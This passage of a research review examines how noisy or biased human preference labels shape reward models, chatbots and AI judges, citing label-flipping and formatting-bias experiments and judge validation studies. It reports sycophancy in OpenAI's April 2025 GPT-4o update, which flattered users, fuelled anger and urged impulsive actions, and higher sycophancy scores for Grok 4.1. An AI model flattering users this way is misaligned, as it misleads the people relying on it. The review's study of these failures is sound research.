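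That result is less informative than it seems. To get 45% of the summary labels wrong in the second condition, the researchers had to divide every difference in quality by 8, which made the labels close to random even in clear cases. At low error rates, no type of error did much damage, so a difference between the types would be hard to detect. Also, none of the three conditions had errors that favoured a particular kind of answer.

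Pan and colleagues argue that noise is concentrated in complex or ambiguous prompts, and they criticise earlier methods for assuming otherwise. But their experiments don't test this, because they flipped labels at fixed rates that were the same for simple and ambiguous prompts. In some additional tests they flipped positive labels twice as often as negative ones, or the reverse, and their method did about equally well.

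In a model by Xu and colleagues, the chance that a label is flipped depends on the length of the answers, how predictable the text is to a language model, and how far apart the two answers score. Raters might well make more mistakes on two long answers than on two short ones. But the model uses only the average length and the size of the difference, not which answer is longer. It can therefore represent raters who make mistakes because long texts tire them, but it can't directly represent a systematic error in favour of longer answers.

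Afsharrad and colleagues compared random with systematic error in HelpSteer2, a dataset in which raters mark how much better one answer is than another on a seven-point scale from −3 to 3. In the random condition, they replaced labels with any of the seven values. In the "systematic shift" condition, they moved labels by one point. They then trained reward models with 8 billion parameters and tested them on RewardBench, a standard set of comparisons.

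| Share of labels corrupted | Accuracy after one-point shifts | Accuracy after random replacement |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.3% | 84.3% |
| 25% | 82.8% | 80.4% |
| 50% | 82.9% | 75.7% |
| 75% | 80.8% | 72.2% |
| 100% | 84.6% | 53.2% |

The researchers conclude that their reward model tolerates systematic bias, since accuracy was no lower when every label had shifted. But the experiment didn't include a systematic error, which would move labels in a consistent direction, as when raters always add a point for the longer answer. Each label instead moved up or down with equal probability, so the shifts cancel out on average. The shifts also never reverse a preference, since a "slightly better" can become a tie or a "better" but not a "slightly worse".

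The random condition is more useful, and it agrees well with the 2024 results once the share of labels replaced is converted to the share of preferences reversed. A random integer from −3 to 3 has the opposite sign from the original label only three times in seven, so replacing 75% of labels reverses about 32% of the preferences and turns another 11% into ties. The reward model kept 86% of its original accuracy, in the middle of the 79–95% range that Shen and colleagues found with 30% of labels flipped.

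### A few hundred biased pairs

It takes far fewer errors to affect a model when the errors are systematic. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues tested this with formatting. They removed every example containing bold text or lists from UltraFeedback, a dataset labelled by GPT-4. They then added a small number of pairs in which the answers were identical except that one used bold text or a list, and labelled the formatted answer as better.

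Researchers trained 8-billion-parameter reward models on the mixture and measured how often each model preferred the formatted version of an answer to the plain one. An unbiased model should prefer the formatted version about half the time.

| Biased pairs added, as a share of the data | Prefers bold text | Prefers lists |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| 0.14% | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 66.0% | 74.0% |
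| 0.70% | 88.0% | 77.5% |

The dataset had at most 71,600 pairs, so 0.7% of it is no more than about 500 pairs. Consistent labels on less than 1% of the data were enough to create a strong preference in this experiment, while random flips in 30% of the data barely changed most of the reward models in the 2024 study.

The difference comes from how much evidence the model had about each feature. The biased pairs were a tiny part of the dataset, but they were the only pairs that contained the format, and they all favored it. This doesn't show that one eccentric rater in 150 could have the same effect on an ordinary dataset, where thousands of other pairs include lists in the losing answer. The result is most relevant to rare features, such as an unusual topic that only a few raters see.

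A mild imbalance in ordinary data can produce a consistent preference in a reward model. In the unfiltered UltraFeedback data, lists appear in 34.5% of preferred answers and 27.9% of rejected ones. A reward model trained on comparisons from that dataset chose the version with a list 92.5% of the time when the answers were otherwise identical. This figure shows how often the model preferred lists, not how strongly, because a model that gave every list a tiny bonus would choose the list in every such pair.

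The same imbalance exists in human ratings. In 50,000 conversations from the LMSYS chatbot arena, 38.8% of the answers users preferred contained lists, compared with 31.7% of those they rejected. Preferred answers were also longer, averaging 192 words against 160. Some of this preference is probably reasonable, since a list can make an answer easier to use. But the reward model cannot distinguish cases where the list helped from cases where it merely came with a better answer.

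The experiment next tested whether the bias was large enough to change a policy. The researchers first trained a chatbot that already used a lot of bold text and lists. Its use of them increased whichever reward model was used, including the one trained without any biased pairs, so filtering the formats out of the training data had evidently not been enough to prevent the increase.

They then compared training methods, starting from a base model that used bold text and lists much less often, with the reward model biased towards both formats. In offline training, the starting policy writes all the answers, the reward model scores them once, and the policy learns from the scored answers. In online training, the policy keeps writing new answers as it changes, and the reward model scores those too. Both online methods tested, an iterative version of DPO and the reinforcement learning algorithm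 PPO, produced more bold text and lists than offline DPO.

The number of scored answers doesn't explain this, because the researchers kept it equal for offline and repeated DPO. After the first of three rounds, using a third of the prompts, repeated DPO was already about as biased as offline DPO was after using all of them. Each new round then began with a policy that used more formatting, which gave the reward model more formatted answers to favour. This matches the earlier analysis of how optimisation magnifies a small bias, though here the researchers introduced the bias themselves and so know its source.

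Removing the bias was harder than adding it. Deleting every pair that contained the formats removed 57% of the data and made the reward model less accurate. Training the model to score quality and formatting separately worked better. Preference for the formatted versions dropped to between 50% and 53%, with little or no loss of accuracy on most tests. The researchers had to know which feature to look for to use this method.

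### Labels that answer a different question

Formatting bias is fairly harmless, but *Judging facts, judging norms* (Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues, 2023) examined a bias that could affect people directly. Its raters made no obvious mistakes. The study used simple invented rules for office or school clothing, school meals, dogs in apartment buildings and comments in an online forum. Each rule prohibited three things, such as high sugar content in a meal.

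One group of raters saw the rule and said whether each item broke it. A second group, who never saw the rule, said only whether each of the three features was present. If a rater in the second group marked any feature, the researchers counted the item as a violation. Logically, the two methods should give the same results. Each setting had 2,000 items, with 20 raters per item in each group.

Raters asked about facts produced more violations in all four settings. The average gap was less than 8 percentage points for clothing and comments, and 15–20 points for meals and dogs. It was often larger for items the raters disagreed on. Telling the second group about the setting, for example that the clothes were for an office or school, didn't remove the gap.

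Balagopalan and colleagues suggest that people give the benefit of the doubt when judging a violation. Calling a borderline skirt "short" only describes it, while saying that someone broke the dress code could get that person into trouble. The study didn't test this explanation directly.

The researchers then trained image and text classifiers on each set of labels and tested them against raters' direct judgments of violations. Models trained on the factual labels were less accurate and wrongly reported violations more often. The loss of accuracy was as large as that from adding 20–40% random noise to the training labels or throwing away 50–95% of the data.

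Models with the same accuracy can still behave differently, though. Suppose 200 of 1,000 comments break a forum's rules, and two models each misjudge 100 comments. The first wrongly flags 50 and misses 50, so it flags 200. The second wrongly flags 90 and misses 10, so it flags 280. Both are 90% accurate, but the second is much harsher on the forum's users. Expressing a bias as an equivalent noise rate shows how much it affects accuracy, but not who is harmed by the errors.

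These models were small classifiers, not chatbots. The study shows that they inherited a harsh standard, but it doesn't show that training made the standard harsher. The same problem could arise whenever a developer breaks a judgment into factual questions and calculates the verdict from the answers, which is how many rubrics work.

### How real errors differ from artificial ones

Real mistakes probably fall on ambiguous comparisons more often than random flips do, and a model learns little from those comparisons anyway. In *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) looked for doubtful labels already in HH-RLHF instead of adding errors. They trained ten reward models on the data and averaged the score gap between the chosen and rejected answers in each pair. In one pair, a user wants help planning a running routine, and both answers ask what kind.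 The average gap for that pair was 0.003.

They then divided the data into tenths by the size of this gap and trained a new reward model on each. Models trained on the third- and fourth-lowest tenths, where the gaps were close to zero, did about as well as guessing. If tired raters mostly make mistakes on pairs like these, flipping labels at random exaggerates the harm, because it corrupts clear comparisons as often as close ones.

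Models trained on the lowest fifth did worse than guessing, and reversing those labels improved the models. This suggests that many of the labels were wrong, but the method can't distinguish mistakes from the judgments of a minority of raters who consistently apply a different standard, because either would conflict with the rest of the data. Removing or reversing such labels might therefore erase a legitimate view along with the errors.

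Estimates of how much noise a dataset already contains are also uncertain. In about a quarter of the HH-RLHF pairs, the ten reward models scored the rejected answer higher on average, while Pan and colleagues flagged 39% of the same dataset using software that looks for suspicious labels. If a quarter of the labels were already wrong, flipping 30% at random would leave 40% wrong, and if 39% were already wrong, it would leave 46%. These existing errors may be why reward models trained on HH-RLHF tended to hold up less well than those trained on other datasets.

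Artificial errors can be a good substitute for human ones when questions have clear answers. In one experiment in *LARP* (2025), a study of how to filter unreliable data, researchers replaced random errors in image labels with real ones made by crowd workers, who had mislabelled 17% of the pictures. The results were similar. But few questions about a chatbot's tone or caution have answers as clear as what a picture shows.

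A more basic limitation is that most of these experiments treat the original labels as correct. When researchers flip some training labels and test against unchanged labels from the same raters, any bias the raters share appears in both sets, so a reward model scores higher if it learns that bias. In the experiments with a perfect rater, any bias in that rater's scores counts as correct by definition.

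Comparing labels with an independent standard can reveal errors that such tests miss. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) compared human preferences with the true reward in two simulated tasks where a robot hand manipulates a pen. People's choices contradicted the reward 55% of the time in one task and 60% in the other. The paper calls this noise and compares it with random flips, which ruined performance in a different task as the share of flipped labels approached 50%. But purely random mistakes shouldn't push the error rate above 50%, except by chance in a small sample. The raters may have been judging something else, such as how natural the movement looked. If so, training on more of these labels would make a model better at predicting the raters' choices but worse at the task.

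## What trained and deployed models show of their raters' habits

Researchers who add errors to a dataset know which labels are wrong, but they don't find out what models learn from the inconsistencies already there. In *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025) compared raters' choices in unaltered preference data with the choices of reward models and language models trained on that data. They checked every choice against a list of principles to measure people and models in the same way.

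### Checking choices against principles

The list's 21 principles, such as "be helpful", "avoid harm" and "reject cruelty", came from an earlier project on writing a constitution with public input. The researchers applied them to 2,354 pairs of answers from the harmlessness part of HH-RLHF and 16,422 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF, all held back for testing. For each pair and principle, they asked GPT-4o which answer followed the principle better, and allowed it to choose neither.

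A pair counted as a consensus if at least one principle favoured an answer and none favoured the other, as a conflict if principles favoured different answers, and as indifferent if no principle favoured either. Conflicts made up 15–20% of the pairs. In one, a user asks how to convince a friend that atheism is "the way to go". One answer asks how the user wants to persuade the friend, which GPT-4o considered more helpful and obedient. The other asks what the user understands about how belief in God can be good for the friend, which GPT-4o considered more balanced and less harmful. The rater chose the second answer.

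Buyl and colleagues used consensus pairs to measure "arbitrariness", the share of these pairs in which a rater chose the answer the principles opposed. They used conflicts between principles to work out each rater's priorities. If a rater sides with "avoid harm" over "be helpful" in 80% of the conflicts between them, "avoid harm" should get a weight about 1.39 higher, as in the Bradley-Terry formula. Fitting one set of weights to all the conflicts ranks the principles.

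The last measure, "discrepancy", is the share of pairs of principles that appear in opposite orders in two rankings. The 21 principles form 210 pairs, so a discrepancy of 10% means about 21 pairs are reversed. Two unrelated rankings would have a discrepancy of about 50%.

### What the raters' 28.9% means

Human raters went against the consensus in 28.9% of such cases in HH-RLHF. In PKU-SafeRLHF, they did so in 14.4% of cases when giving an overall preference, 14.0% when judging safety and 20.0% when judging helpfulness.

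These figures are not error rates, because the raters weren't working from this list of principles. Anthropic let its crowd workers decide for themselves what "harmless" meant, and PKU's raters judged helpfulness separately from safety. A rater who followed instructions and picked the more helpful of two answers would still count as arbitrary if every relevant principle concerned safety. A consensus can also rest on a single principle if the other 20 are neutral, and each of the 21 was neutral on more than half of the pairs.

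The figures also depend on GPT-4o applying each principle correctly. Buyl and colleagues chose it partly for its results on other benchmarks, and they discarded cases where its verdict changed with the order of the answers (0.7% in HH-RLHF and 3% in PKU-SafeRLHF). That removes one kind of inconsistency, but GPT-4o could still misapply a principle the same way every time. When tested as a rater, GPT-4o went against the consensus less than 1% of the time, which mostly shows that its judgments are consistent with each other. The researchers acknowledge that even a principle like "reject cruelty" takes judgment to apply.

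### From raters to reward models to language models

The researchers trained reward models on each dataset, starting from instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3 8B and Mistral-7B. They then used these reward models to train the same two language models with PPO.

| | Against consensus, HH-RLHF | Against consensus, PKU | Discrepancy with raters, HH-RLHF | Discrepancy with raters, PKU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
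| Human raters | 28.9% | 14.4% | – | – |
| Llama-3 reward model | 21.8% | 13.6% | 14.3% | 15.9% |
| Mistral reward model | 22.9% | 13.1% | 20.5% | 16.1% |
| Llama-3 before RLHF | 66.1% | 48.2% | 69.0% | 51.3% |
| Llama-3 after RLHF | 67.3% | 50.3% | 71.2% | 51.9% |
| Mistral before RLHF | 8.0% | 58.7% | 39.1% | 42.3% |
| Mistral after RLHF | 9.1% | 60.1% | 43.9% | 48.2% |

The reward models copied the raters' priorities fairly closely. Before this training, Llama-3 ranked most pairs of principles on HH-RLHF in the opposite order to the raters. The reward model built from it reversed only about one pair in seven. The reward models were tested on data they hadn't seen, so they hadn't just memorised the labels.

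The reward models also went against the consensus less often than the raters did on HH-RLHF. That would happen if some of the raters' departures from the consensus were random and cancelled out in training. The remaining disagreement, about 22%, could come from a bias that many raters share, from GPT-4o's misreadings or from the reward models' own mistakes, and the data don't show how much each contributes.

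The language models don't seem to have picked up the raters' priorities. Training with the reward models changed each discrepancy by less than its standard error, and every change was slightly away from the raters. The language models' priorities already differed from the raters' before RLHF, and the results give no evidence that training amplified anything.

The measurement may have missed some of the effect. Buyl and colleagues read a reward model's preference from its scores, but they asked the language models which of two existing answers was better. RLHF trains a model to write answers that score well, not to compare existing ones. A chatbot could therefore have learned to write what the raters liked without changing how it compares answers.

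Razeghi (2026) argues in *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* that the more a model's own answers differ from those in an audit, the more the audit can miss. For example, a chatbot given an unclear request might ask a question, refuse or give a tentative answer, and a test with two fixed answers can't show how often it does each.

### What does pass from a reward model to a chatbot

An earlier paper, *The Trickle-Down Impact of Reward (In-)Consistency on RLHF* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2024), found that changing a reward model can change the chatbot trained with it. The researchers tested whether reward models could match similar questions to their answers, such as what RAM and ROM stand for. Reward models with 7 billion parameters picked the right answer 53.6% of the time, barely better than guessing, while a majority vote of three of the researchers was right 82.8% of the time. The same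 kind of reward model scored 75.6% on ordinary preference tests, which had hidden the problem.

The researchers then trained two chatbots on questions from Stack Exchange, one with a standard reward model and the other with a reward model that had extra training on pairs of similar questions. Human judges preferred the second chatbot's answer on 42.2% of 500 questions and the first's on 31.1%, and were unsure about the rest. The second chatbot's answers were more useful, but hardly more factual.

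Because the researchers changed the reward model themselves, the experiment is better evidence of cause than a correlation between existing models would be. But the extra training may have improved the reward model in ways other than consistency, and with only one chatbot of each kind, some of the difference could be chance. The experiment also provides little evidence about raters. People did well on the test that the reward models failed, so the inconsistency probably came from training the reward models rather than from human judgment.

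Values may be harder to pass on than usefulness. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) tracked models' positions on topics such as immigration and abortion during training. Most of the change came early, in supervised fine-tuning, where a model learns to imitate example answers. Later training with PPO on HH-RLHF, a dataset of preference pairs, barely moved the models' positions. In most pairs, the chosen and rejected answers took similar positions and differed mainly in style, so the labels provided little signal for shifting those positions.

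Stronger labels alone weren't enough to change a model's position. Bhatia and colleagues made 9,453 pairs of answers that took opposite sides, but PPO still left one model's position on immigration almost unchanged, probably because of the penalty for moving away from its starting point. The position moved more when they reduced that penalty. DPO raised the same model's support for immigration by 53 percentage points when the labels favoured support, which the model already leaned towards. The penalty could also explain why the priorities in the study by Buyl and colleagues reached the reward model but not the model trained with it, since that study used PPO with a similar penalty.

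A model can exaggerate a split in opinion when its training data cover the question directly. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) used US survey questions on which the majorities of two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, gave different answers. They varied each group's share of the training examples from 0% to 100%, then trained three models in five ways, using supervised fine-tuning alone or followed by DPO, GRPO (a reinforcement learning method), or both.

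On reworded versions of the training questions, models trained in any of the five ways sided with the larger group more often than the training examples did. This exaggeration was weakest when training ended with GRPO, and it mostly disappeared when the models reasoned before answering. On questions the training hadn't covered, the models' answers shifted less. The experiment used survey majorities, which are tidier than real raters' labels, but it shows that a model can reproduce the same mix of opinions nearly in proportion or clearly exaggerate it, depending on how the developer trains and tests the model.

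### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

After OpenAI added a new source of human judgment in its April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, the model flattered users. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it also validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

The new judgments came from users clicking thumbs-up or thumbs-down on ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI added these clicks as a reward signal alongside measures of qualities such as correctness and safety. Users rate answers to their own prompts and have no guidelines, which Shapira and colleagues suspected would make sycophancy worse.

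Before the launch, OpenAI's automated evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. But OpenAI hadn't explicitly asked them to look for sycophancy, and none of its launch evaluations measured it. The company went ahead because of the positive user results, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

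The user test was a weak check on this model. If users tend to reward agreement, a more sycophantic model can do better on both the clicks used in training and the approval measured in the test. The expert testers were useful because they judged the model by a different standard.

OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. By Sunday something was clearly wrong, and that night the company changed ChatGPT's system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

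OpenAI knew some of this directly, including what it had added to training, what its tests found and what its testers said, but it inferred the cause. In its short first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". In a longer account on 2 May, it said more cautiously that changes involving user feedback, memory and fresher data had each looked beneficial but "may have played a part" in combination. OpenAI believed that together these changes had weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check, and that user feedback had "likely" amplified the shift.

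The rollback can't show which change was responsible, because it reversed all of them at once. The direct test would be to retrain the update without the thumbs-up and thumbs-down signal and compare the two versions, but neither account reports such a test. OpenAI's explanation fits the earlier calculations of how optimisation magnifies a small bias, but the accounts don't give figures for how often users' clicks favoured agreeable answers over accurate ones.

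OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process and to consider blocking a launch over behaviour problems, including personality and reliability, even when user tests look good. It also said it would give hands-on testing more weight and consider letting volunteers try some models early. Most of these changes are checks on the finished model, but OpenAI's first account also promised to change how the company collects and uses feedback, so that long-term satisfaction counts for more.

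### Accounts from 2025 and 2026

xAI's Grok 4.1 followed a similar pattern in November 2025, though with less explanation. xAI reported that people preferred it to the previous model 64.78% of the time in blind comparisons on live traffic. xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) lists sycophancy as a "concerning" tendency that the company measures. As Gizmodo's *They Updated Grok. It's Very Eager to Please* noted, the card gives sycophancy scores of 0.19 and 0.23 for the two versions of Grok 4.1, compared with 0.07 for the previous model.

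The model that people preferred was therefore more sycophantic, but that may not be why they preferred it. It also did very well on tests of creative writing and emotional intelligence, according to The Decoder's *Grok 4.1 tops emotional intelligence scores yet drifts into sycophancy*. Separating these explanations would require checking whether it still won when neither answer was sycophantic. For a later model, xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) says that training penalises sycophancy and other harmful tendencies, whose severity a language model judges.

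OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces a more trivial habit in much greater detail, explaining why the company's models kept mentioning goblins and gremlins. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. OpenAI later found that ChatGPT's optional "Nerdy" personality produced 2.5% of answers but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin". The word therefore appeared about 78 times as often per answer in that personality as in the rest of ChatGPT.

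OpenAI then compared answers to the same training tasks with and without the creature words. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI checked, the reward signal for the Nerdy personality gave higher scores to the answers with creature words. As these words became more common in Nerdy answers during training, they increased by nearly the same proportion in answers without that personality, even though the reward applied only to Nerdy ones. Some of the model's answers containing goblins also ended up in later training data, which could have reinforced the habit.

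This is better evidence than OpenAI gave for the GPT-4o update, because it includes how the reward signal scored the behaviour. It also clearly shows a flaw spreading beyond the setting in which training rewarded it. But OpenAI doesn't say whether human ratings, an AI judge or something else produced the Nerdy reward, so the goblins can't be attributed to raters.

### Working back from a model to its raters

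Raters who lean in opposite directions can produce the same finished model. In the earlier worked example, the base model agreed with users' mistakes 20% of the time, and raters who favoured agreement raised that to 65%. If the base model had instead agreed 80% of the time, then at optimisation strength 1, raters who preferred the correction 68% of the time would have lowered the rate to the same 65%. Someone who saw only the finished chatbot might blame this second group of raters for a problem they had reduced.

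Some differences between base models survive training on human preferences. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, trained reward models from Llama and Gemma on identical data and used them to score every possible one-word answer to questions such as what is "the greatest thing ever". Those built on Llama gave relatively higher scores to words about individual achievement, and those built on Gemma to words about relationships. The gap narrowed during training but remained after about 77,000 comparisons. It had mostly closed after roughly 100,000, but a reward model built on a third base model, Qwen, still differed from both at that point. One-word answers are a narrow test, but the raters' labels can't explain the difference, because every model was trained on the same ones.

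A close match between a model and a group of raters doesn't prove that the model learned from them. In the study by Buyl and colleagues, DeepSeek-V3 had a discrepancy of 16.1% with the PKU raters, the same as the Mistral reward model trained on those raters' labels. The researchers hadn't trained DeepSeek-V3. It may have seen similar data elsewhere or arrived at similar priorities in another way.

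A model can pick up the habits of raters who worked on a different model. Liu and colleagues trained smaller models on data produced by models with a known political lean. The smaller models acquired the lean even though the data contained no explicit opinion questions. A developer that trains a chatbot partly on another company's outputs could therefore miss the source of a bias if it audits only its own raters.

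Testing a finished model can show that it has a bias, and comparing successive versions can show when the bias appeared, but neither can show that raters caused it. Buyl and colleagues came close to showing this for reward models because they had the raters' labels and could test the starting models. Outsiders can't do the same for GPT-4o because OpenAI hasn't published the users' clicks or a version of the update trained without them.

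## AI judges checked against human ratings that disagree

Inconsistent human ratings can distort the evaluation of an AI judge even if the judge never trains on them. Developers choose and approve judges by comparing the judges' scores with human ratings, so flawed ratings can make a judge look better or worse than it is.

Developers usually validate a judge on items that several people have rated. They average each item's human scores or take the majority vote, then measure how closely the judge's ratings match the results. A common measure is correlation, which is 1 if the two sets of scores rise and fall together perfectly and 0 if they are unrelated. Constant differences don't affect correlation, so a judge that scores every answer one point too low can still have a correlation of 1. Kappa would reveal this error because it counts matching verdicts.

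### How unreliable ratings cap a judge's correlation

Suppose a panel's average score for each item is the raters' shared judgement plus random error. The panel's reliability, $R$, is the share of the variation in its scores that comes from the shared judgement. If the judge's mistakes are unrelated to the raters' random errors, then

$$\text{corr}(\text{judge}, \text{panel}) = \text{corr}(\text{judge}, \text{shared judgement}) \times \sqrt{R}$$

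The first term on the right can't exceed 1, so a judge's expected correlation can't exceed $\sqrt{R}$. Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, estimates a reliability of 0.79 for three experts who scored the coherence of summaries. Even a judge that reproduced the experts' shared judgement exactly would reach a correlation of only about 0.89.

More raters raise the ceiling, because their random errors cancel out. If one rater has reliability $R_1$, the average of $k$ raters has

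$$R_k = \frac{k R_1}{1 + (k-1) R_1}$$

A single expert's coherence scores had a reliability of 0.56, which limits a judge's correlation with those scores to 0.75. Averaging the scores of ten such experts would raise the ceiling to 0.96. When raters are very unreliable, the ceiling can be so low that a correlation is little help in assessing the judge. The three psychiatrists described earlier had an intraclass correlation of 0.09 on one factor, which would cap a judge's correlation with one psychiatrist's scores at 0.30.

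Researchers can use the same formula to correct for the raters' random errors. A judge with a correlation of 0.57 and a ceiling of 0.89 would have a correlation of about 0.64 with the panel's ratings if those ratings had no random error. But the correction doesn't remove systematic error. If every rater favours longer answers, that preference counts as part of their shared judgement, and a judge with the same preference can reach the ceiling.

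### One judge and two panels

Narayanan shows how much an AI judge's result can depend on who rated the items. The public dataset SummEval contains 1,600 summaries, produced by 16 systems that each summarised the same 100 news articles. Three experts and five crowdworkers rated every summary from 1 to 5 on four qualities. Narayanan had a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 language model score the same summaries, then compared its scores with the experts' average and with the crowdworkers' average.

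| Quality | Judge and experts | Judge and crowdworkers | Experts and crowdworkers | One crowdworker and the other four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 0.57 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.63 |
| Consistency with the article | 0.61 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.63 |
| Fluency | 0.43 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.62 |
| Relevance | 0.59 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.61 |

A developer with only the experts' ratings might consider this judge fairly good, while one with only the crowdworkers' ratings would consider it useless. Each crowdworker's scores correlated at over 0.6 with the average of the other four, so the scores weren't random. The panel's reliability was about 0.83, which limits a judge's correlation with its average scores to about 0.91. Correcting for random error would therefore raise the judge's correlation with the crowdworkers on coherence only from 0.030 to 0.033.

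A weak judge doesn't explain the gap either, since the experts predicted the crowdworkers' ratings no better than the judge did. Narayanan also tried smaller models from the same family. The average correlation with the experts rose from 0.13 for the smallest model to 0.55 for the largest, which has 64 times as many parameters, but the correlation with the crowdworkers never exceeded 0.06.

The crowdworkers' scores seem to reflect the article being summarised more than differences between the summaries. The system that wrote a summary explained 18–34% of the variation in the experts' scores, but about 1% of the variation in the crowdworkers' scores, which is what chance would produce. The crowdworkers' average scores would therefore be little use for choosing the best summarising system. The article explained 11–16% of the variation in their scores, compared with about 6% expected by chance.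 They may have reacted to an article's subject or difficulty, although Narayanan doesn't identify the cause.

The two panels also followed different procedures, though they had the same instructions. The crowdworkers rated everything once, alone, while the experts rated everything twice and could see one another's first scores during the second round. SummEval reports that this raised the experts' agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, from 0.41 to 0.71. The crowdworkers' alpha was 0.49, so before the experts saw each other's scores, they agreed slightly less than the crowdworkers did.

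Some experts may have noticed real mistakes in the second round, while others may have just moved towards their colleagues' ratings. In either case their errors were no longer independent, so the ceiling of 0.89 is probably too high. The panels also followed different procedures, so the gap between them may not come from expertise. Narayanan warns against concluding that crowdworkers do poor work, and notes that SummEval screened its crowdworkers and paid them an average of $12 an hour.

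Narayanan also writes that the judge "inherits the expert construct faithfully", which seems too strong. After correction for random error, the judge's correlations with the experts range from about 0.46 on fluency to 0.70 on relevance, so it still misses much of what they agree on.

The study covers one dataset and one family of models, but there is other evidence that experts and crowdworkers can measure different things. Narayanan cites 2021 work by Freitag and colleagues, who found that professional translators and crowdworkers ranked machine translation systems quite differently.

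The test is hard to repeat elsewhere because few datasets keep the necessary ratings. Of 13 resources Narayanan examined, only SummEval had everything needed for an item-by-item comparison. Others had a single pool of raters or had merged the raters' labels. HelpSteer2 collected up to five ratings per item but publishes only the three that agree best, which makes its raters look more reliable than they were.

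### When more than one rating is defensible

Even a single panel can mislead a developer if its members had to choose one rating when they thought several were reasonable. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, call this "rating indeterminacy". An insult between friends, for instance, might be toxic under one reading of the guidelines and harmless under another. A rater who sees both readings but has to answer "toxic" or "not toxic" will choose one, and the label won't record that the other also seemed reasonable.

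People and judges may settle such cases differently, which is a problem for validation. In an example adapted from Guerdan and colleagues, 100 people and two judges, W and Z, assess the same post. Each judge answers 100 times because a language model's answers can vary.

| | Only "toxic" is reasonable | Only "not toxic" is reasonable | Both are reasonable | "Toxic" when forced to choose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
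| People | 40 | 50 | 10 | 40 |
| Judge W | 40 | 50 | 10 | 50 |
| Judge Z | 0 | 60 | 40 | 40 |

Judge W's assessment of the post matches the people's exactly. But when both labels seem reasonable, people answer "not toxic" and judge W answers "toxic", so their forced choices differ. Judge Z's assessment is very different, and it never rates the post as clearly toxic. Like judge W, it answers "toxic" when both labels seem reasonable, which happens to produce the same forced choices as the people's. Validation based on forced choices would therefore give judge Z a perfect score and select it over judge W.

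This could affect real decisions. Suppose a website hides any post that at least half of people could reasonably call toxic. Fifty of the 100 people accept the label "toxic", including those who accept both labels, so the site should hide the post. Judge W also accepts "toxic" 50 times and would hide the post, but judge Z accepts it only 40 times and would leave the post up.

When raters must pick one answer, many different sets of opinions can produce the same choices, so adding raters wouldn't solve the problem. Guerdan and colleagues prove that researchers can infer the opinions from the choices only if raters have instructions for answering every unclear case. One solution is to add a "maybe" option and tell raters to use it whenever both answers are reasonable.

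Guerdan and colleagues' published experiments covered 11 rating tasks and nine commercial models. Standard validation sometimes selected judges that performed up to 31% worse than those selected by the researchers' own method. In an earlier version of the paper, which tested eight models, Mistral Small matched people's filtering decisions best on a toxicity task, but it ranked seventh when validated with forced-choice ratings. Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked first, although its decisions were 30% less consistent with people's than Mistral Small's.

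However, the datasets recorded only people's forced choices, so in the earlier version the researchers had to assume how often raters who chose one label would also have accepted the other. They tried a range of assumptions based on how the AI judges behaved. The experiments show that forced choices can lead to serious mistakes under plausible conditions, but they don't show how often developers have selected the wrong judge.

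Guerdan and colleagues recommend asking raters to mark every label they consider reasonable. If a developer already has ratings that forced people to pick one label, people can rate a small sample in both formats. In the experiments, 100 such items were enough to select judges almost as well as with complete data. Marking every reasonable label may be easier than choosing between "yes" and "no", but it could take much longer on a task with many options.

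### Items that divide people

A judge's average score can also hide how it performs on easy and difficult items. In *Beyond correlation*, Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2024) separated items by how much people agreed on them. In one dataset, MNLI, five people had labelled how the two sentences in each pair relate in meaning. The researchers used Claude 3 Sonnet as the AI judge and took the most common of its repeated answers. The two right-hand columns of the table below give Krippendorff's alpha.

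| Raters who chose the most common label | Share of items | People with one another | Judge with the majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five | 58% | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| Four of five | 25% | 0.39 | 0.66 |
| Three or fewer | 16% | 0.04 | 0.37 |
| All items | 100% | 0.70 | 0.72 |

The judge does worse than a person where people are unanimous and better where they disagree, which is why it looks as good as a person in the bottom row. Elangovan and colleagues conclude that this apparent similarity comes largely from items with uncertain labels, and they found similar patterns with other models and tasks.

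They also show that when people disagree on an item, random answers can agree with them more often than they agree with each other. If two people give opposite answers to a yes-or-no question, their agreement with each other is 0%. A coin toss always matches one of them, so it agrees with each person about half the time.

The comparison on unanimous items is biased against the judge, though. People score 1.00 there only because the researchers selected items on which those same people agreed. Suppose six equally good raters each label 90% of yes-or-no items correctly, and their mistakes are independent. When the first five agree, they will almost always be right, but the sixth will match them only 90% of the time. Claude 3 Sonnet matched people on 89% of the unanimous MNLI items, so the gap doesn't prove that it was worse than another person would be. A fairer test would hold out one rater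 and compare both that rater and the judge with the others.

Items with unanimous human labels are still valuable for finding an AI judge's mistakes. If five people independently give the same label and the judge gives another, the discrepancy is probably worth investigating. Disagreement with a three-to-two majority is much weaker evidence against the judge.

### Where judges match people and where they don't

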